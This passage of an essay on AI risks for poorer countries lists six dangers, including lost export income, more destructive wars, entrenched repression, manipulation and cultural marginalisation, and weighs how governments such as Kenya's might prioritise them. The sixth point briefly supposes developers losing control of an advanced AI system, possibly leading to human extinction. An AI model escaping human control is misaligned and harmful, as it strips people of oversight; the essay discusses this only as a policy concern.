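1. Poorer countries could lose much of their export income. Companies in rich countries have moved call centres, computer services and factories abroad because wages are lower there. If AI can do the work for even less, those companies may bring it home, and most of the profits will go to countries that already lead in AI.
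2. Wars could become more frequent and destructive. Africa, Asia and the Middle East already have the most armed conflicts.
3. Repressive governments could use AI to stay in power for a very long time.
4. People who place a lot of trust in technology could be easier to manipulate.
5. Systems from a few rich countries could push other cultures further to the margins.
6. Developers could lose control of an advanced system, with results that might include human extinction.

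The sixth reason is the same in Nairobi as in San Francisco, but the other five depend on local conditions. A government could act on those five even if it thought extinction very unlikely, which makes the argument useful for winning political support. But it may also lead to different priorities. A trade ministry convinced by the first reason might spend its money on retraining call-centre workers, which would not make AI systems easier to control.

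Governments in poor countries also have little influence over companies in California, and Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that poverty and conflict already take up much of these governments' attention and resources. A sceptic could accept that all six dangers are real and still think that a Kenyan official should work on malaria. The strength of that objection depends on whether countries without large AI companies have any real influence over how those companies behave. ILINA listed this question, which researchers in the hubs have less reason to ask, among its research questions for 2025.
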